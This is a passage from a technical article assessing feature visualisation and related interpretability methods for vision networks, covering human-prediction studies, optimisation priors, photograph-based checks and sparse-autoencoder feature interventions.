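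Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that explanations are mostly meant to predict behaviour on natural inputs. That seems right for most claims about a model, but synthetic images could still be better guides to behaviour on unnatural inputs. The test photographs also came from the extremes of each channel's range, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

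The same group then tried a task on which synthetic images should do better. If a visualisation isolates the cause of an activation, it should help people predict how the activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered one of two square patches in a photograph and asked which version activated the channel more, testing 323 online participants over more than 12,000 trials.

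People scored 60 per cent without any references, 67 or 68 per cent with synthetic ones, and 66 or 67 per cent with the alternatives, including photographs and a mixture of both kinds. Choosing whichever version left the main object visible scored 63 per cent. The synthetic images therefore gave people some information, but no special insight into causes. Photographs probably lost their advantage because both choices were copies of the same picture, so overall resemblance to the references no longer helped. The patches' fixed size also limited how precisely they could cover the important detail.

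Neither experiment compared augmentations, but both could easily be adapted to do so by showing one group affine references, another ColorShift references and a third photographs. The first two groups might describe a channel in the same way and still predict its activations less accurately than the group that saw photographs.

Results from GoogLeNet may also overstate how interpretable newer models are. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a later study by the group, tested nine networks with human participants and found no gain in interpretability from larger models or datasets. The newest models appeared less interpretable than older ones. Fel and colleagues also found a vision transformer harder for people to interpret than ResNet50 or VGG16, and most of the CLIP findings come from vision transformers.

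### Images stronger than any photograph

An optimised image can be a super-stimulus, meaning that it activates a unit far more than the photographs the unit normally receives. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) measured one in a brain encoder, a model that predicts brain-scan responses from the activations of a vision network. They optimised greyscale images for seven visual regions, using five seeds for each.

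All five images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, contained features such as eyes, noses or jaw outlines. The strongest image reached a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. Its activation was about four times the photograph's, but this ratio depends on the baseline because zero on this scale is an average response. Measured from the noise value, the ratio is 3.6. The comparison also uses only one photograph. Testing several thousand would show whether the optimised image exceeds the range for natural images.

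The same study shows that repeated results can mean little on their own. For a region that responds to scenes, all five seeds produced straight, mostly parallel lines. These were the most consistent images for any region, yet Bladon and Bent declined to call them scenes. The image for V3, an early visual region, activated neighbouring V4 more strongly (0.251) than V3 itself (0.179). Two augmentations could easily agree on such an image. Recording the activations of related units as well as the target would show that the image describes the wrong unit.

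Activation doesn't reveal the problem either. Bladon and Bent's clearest face image did not have the highest activation. When they allowed colour, the face image reached an activation of 0.343, almost the same as before, but gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. They attribute these changes to the optimiser using the extra freedom to find adversarial patterns.

### Changing the prior instead of the augmentation

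Comparing recipes with different image priors is a broader test than changing the transforms, because a prior affects every image the optimiser can reach. But differing results are also harder to interpret, since so much has changed at once.

MACO, the 2023 method of Fel and colleagues, keeps the magnitude (strength) $r$ of each spatial frequency constant and optimises only its phase $\varphi$, which sets where the light and dark bands fall:

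$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* presents this as a way to keep the image in the space of natural images. It is a looser constraint than that suggests, because random phases with natural magnitudes give cloudy noise. MACO does prevent the optimiser from adding extra fine texture, which neither affine transforms nor ColorShift can guarantee.

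The choice of which units to visualise can matter more than the prior. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualise the neurons that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, then fed the image back to the classifier. ResNet-50 repeated its original prediction for 92 per cent of images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11 per cent. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions, each meant to represent one property. Visualising those directions instead of raw neurons raised the transformer's figure to 99 per cent. Visualisations of raw neurons might therefore agree under two augmentations and still miss what drove the prediction. Testing whether an image recovers the prediction is partly circular, however, because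 an adversarial image could also recover it.

*VITAL* matches the whole distribution of an image's activations to that of real photographs, because an average and a variance oversimplify real images. It sorts both sets of activations, then pulls each value from the synthetic image towards the photograph value of the same rank. This partly answers the criticism that visualisations activate different units from photographs, because the optimisation directly rewards natural activations. For the same reason, a high similarity score would be less independent evidence for *VITAL* than for an affine recipe.

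*VITAL* beat MACO in classification accuracy on the target model and beat every method it was compared with when the images were evaluated using CLIP. It also did better in two user studies. But some of its images look like paintings, and better recognition doesn't show that the recognisable content came from the unit.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that MACO, *VITAL* and the method of Olah and colleagues all share a deeper bias. Activation maximisation looks for a single extreme image, and hand-designed regularisers then pull that image towards whatever the designer chose to reward, which may not match the distribution of natural images.

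Their alternative is to ask how a feature would change the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$. They look for the distribution closest to $p$ whose average activation $s(x)$ reaches a chosen level. The solution is

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours stronger activations. Imagine a unit with an activation of 5 for fur, 4 for feathers and 0 for anything else, in a world where 1 per cent of photographs show fur and 5 per cent show feathers. With $\beta=1$, about 29 per cent of the samples show fur, 53 per cent feathers and 18 per cent neither. Activation maximisation would tend to show only fur under any augmentation, even though feathers are the more common reason for the unit to be active.

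Zhou and colleagues use the feature's activation to guide a diffusion model, a type of image generator, in order to draw such samples from real images. That brings back the difficulty with learned priors that led Bladon and Bent to use no generator. Their method still has a prior, though a simpler one, because it restricts the image to greyscale and low frequencies.

The two positions are easier to reconcile in an experiment than in principle. With a generator, the researcher can also draw samples at $\beta=0$ to see what it produces without the feature. If dogs wear collars as often in these samples as in those drawn with the feature, the feature probably has nothing to do with collars. Without a generator, photographs can serve as the comparison.

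### Photographs from the whole activation range

Visualisations are usually shown with the photographs that activate the unit most, but those photographs are extremes too. Nine photographs from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 are the top 0.018 per cent. Zhou and colleagues show that a strict cut-off tends to select images that barely pass it, and that a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them.

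A better way to sample is to divide the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal bands and take, say, 20 photographs from each. Raters who don't know which band a photograph came from then record whether it shows the supposed feature. If fur appears in nearly every photograph from the top band but in few from the middle bands, both recipes may have shown what activates the unit most strongly without showing what it usually detects. The rates should be reported separately for each band, because the lower bands normally contain far more photographs.

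This check involves no gradient ascent, so it doesn't share the main weakness of the augmentation test. It can still fail when properties occur together, as grass and cows do, or when the dataset lacks the property that matters. The check can also be sabotaged. Geirhos and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Nanfack and colleagues manipulated which natural images appeared to explain a unit.

### Recolouring and rotating photographs

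Editing a photograph separates properties that occur together. To test whether a unit prefers red, a researcher can recolour the same object several ways and record the activation each time. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* used the outlines of labelled objects to recolour them, setting their hue to red, green or blue, rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, or removing colour.

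The false colours faded only in the reconstructions from DETR, the object detector, where a green stop sign became red again and a grey giraffe became yellow. These pictures alone don't prove that DETR had discarded the colours, because the separate network that makes the pictures can fill in missing information with whatever was common in its training data.

The accuracy test, in which recolouring harmed only ViT, avoids that problem. But ViT classified ImageNet photographs while DETR detected objects in a different set of images, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Recording one unit's activation before and after recolouring would need neither a reconstruction network nor a comparison between tasks.

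Cars and shirts give a fairer test of colour preference than bananas because they come in many colours. A unit for ripe bananas may respond less to a blue banana because it looks less like a banana, even if the unit has no general preference for yellow. Testing several new hues also helps, because if they all lower the activation equally, the unit may be reacting to unfamiliar colours rather than preferring the original one.

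Rotation can test a claim about orientation in the same way. Turning each photograph in steps of 15 degrees gives 12 orientations over half a turn, enough to show whether a unit for diagonal strokes peaks at one angle. A circular mask should cover the corners at every angle, including zero, so that rotation doesn't add new edges. Most objects usually appear upright, so a lower response to an upside-down face may only reflect its unfamiliarity. Plain stripes and textures avoid this problem, though a unit deep in the network may not respond to them.

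### Changing the feature itself

Edits to a photograph change the input, and usually alter many units together. An intervention changes one feature inside the model and leaves the others as they were. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, did this with features from sparse autoencoders. If $h$ is the model's representation of one patch of a photograph, $z_k$ the activation of feature $k$ and $w_k$ its direction, the altered representation is

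$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 2 doubles the feature. A decoder then turns the altered representation back into an image, so people can see what changed. The photographs that activated one feature most strongly suggested that it could represent pale tail feathers, a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which made pale tail feathers the most likely interpretation.

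Gu and colleagues tested whether such images help predict activations. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal language model, different kinds of evidence about a feature and had it choose which of two new photographs activated the feature more. Each test covered 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for a bird dataset and ImageNet, with features from two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

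| Evidence | Birds, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-activation photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| High-activation photographs and interventions | 68.2 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| High- and low-activation photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three | 74.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Adding low-activation photographs helped more than adding interventions in all three columns. Using interventions alongside both kinds of photograph gave higher accuracy than the photographs alone in seven of the study's eight settings, but lower accuracy for DINOv3 on ImageNet. Interventions seem most useful for fine distinctions, such as those between similar birds.

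An intervention can also fail to change a feature as intended. For features of individual patches, the monitored activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues used combinations of patch features to change features of the token that summarises the whole image, and there the figure was 87.0 per cent. The decoder is another learned network and may add details of its own. Running the altered image through the model again, and discarding cases where the feature moved the wrong way, would remove the clearest failures.

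Testing whether the model uses a feature does not require the decoder. A researcher studying CLIP's music unit could reduce its activation on photographs of instruments and measure whether the photographs' similarity to the word "music" falls more than it does after an equally large change to random units. A larger fall would show that the unit affects the match. If the similarity stayed the same, the unit could still be related to music, because other units might carry the same information.
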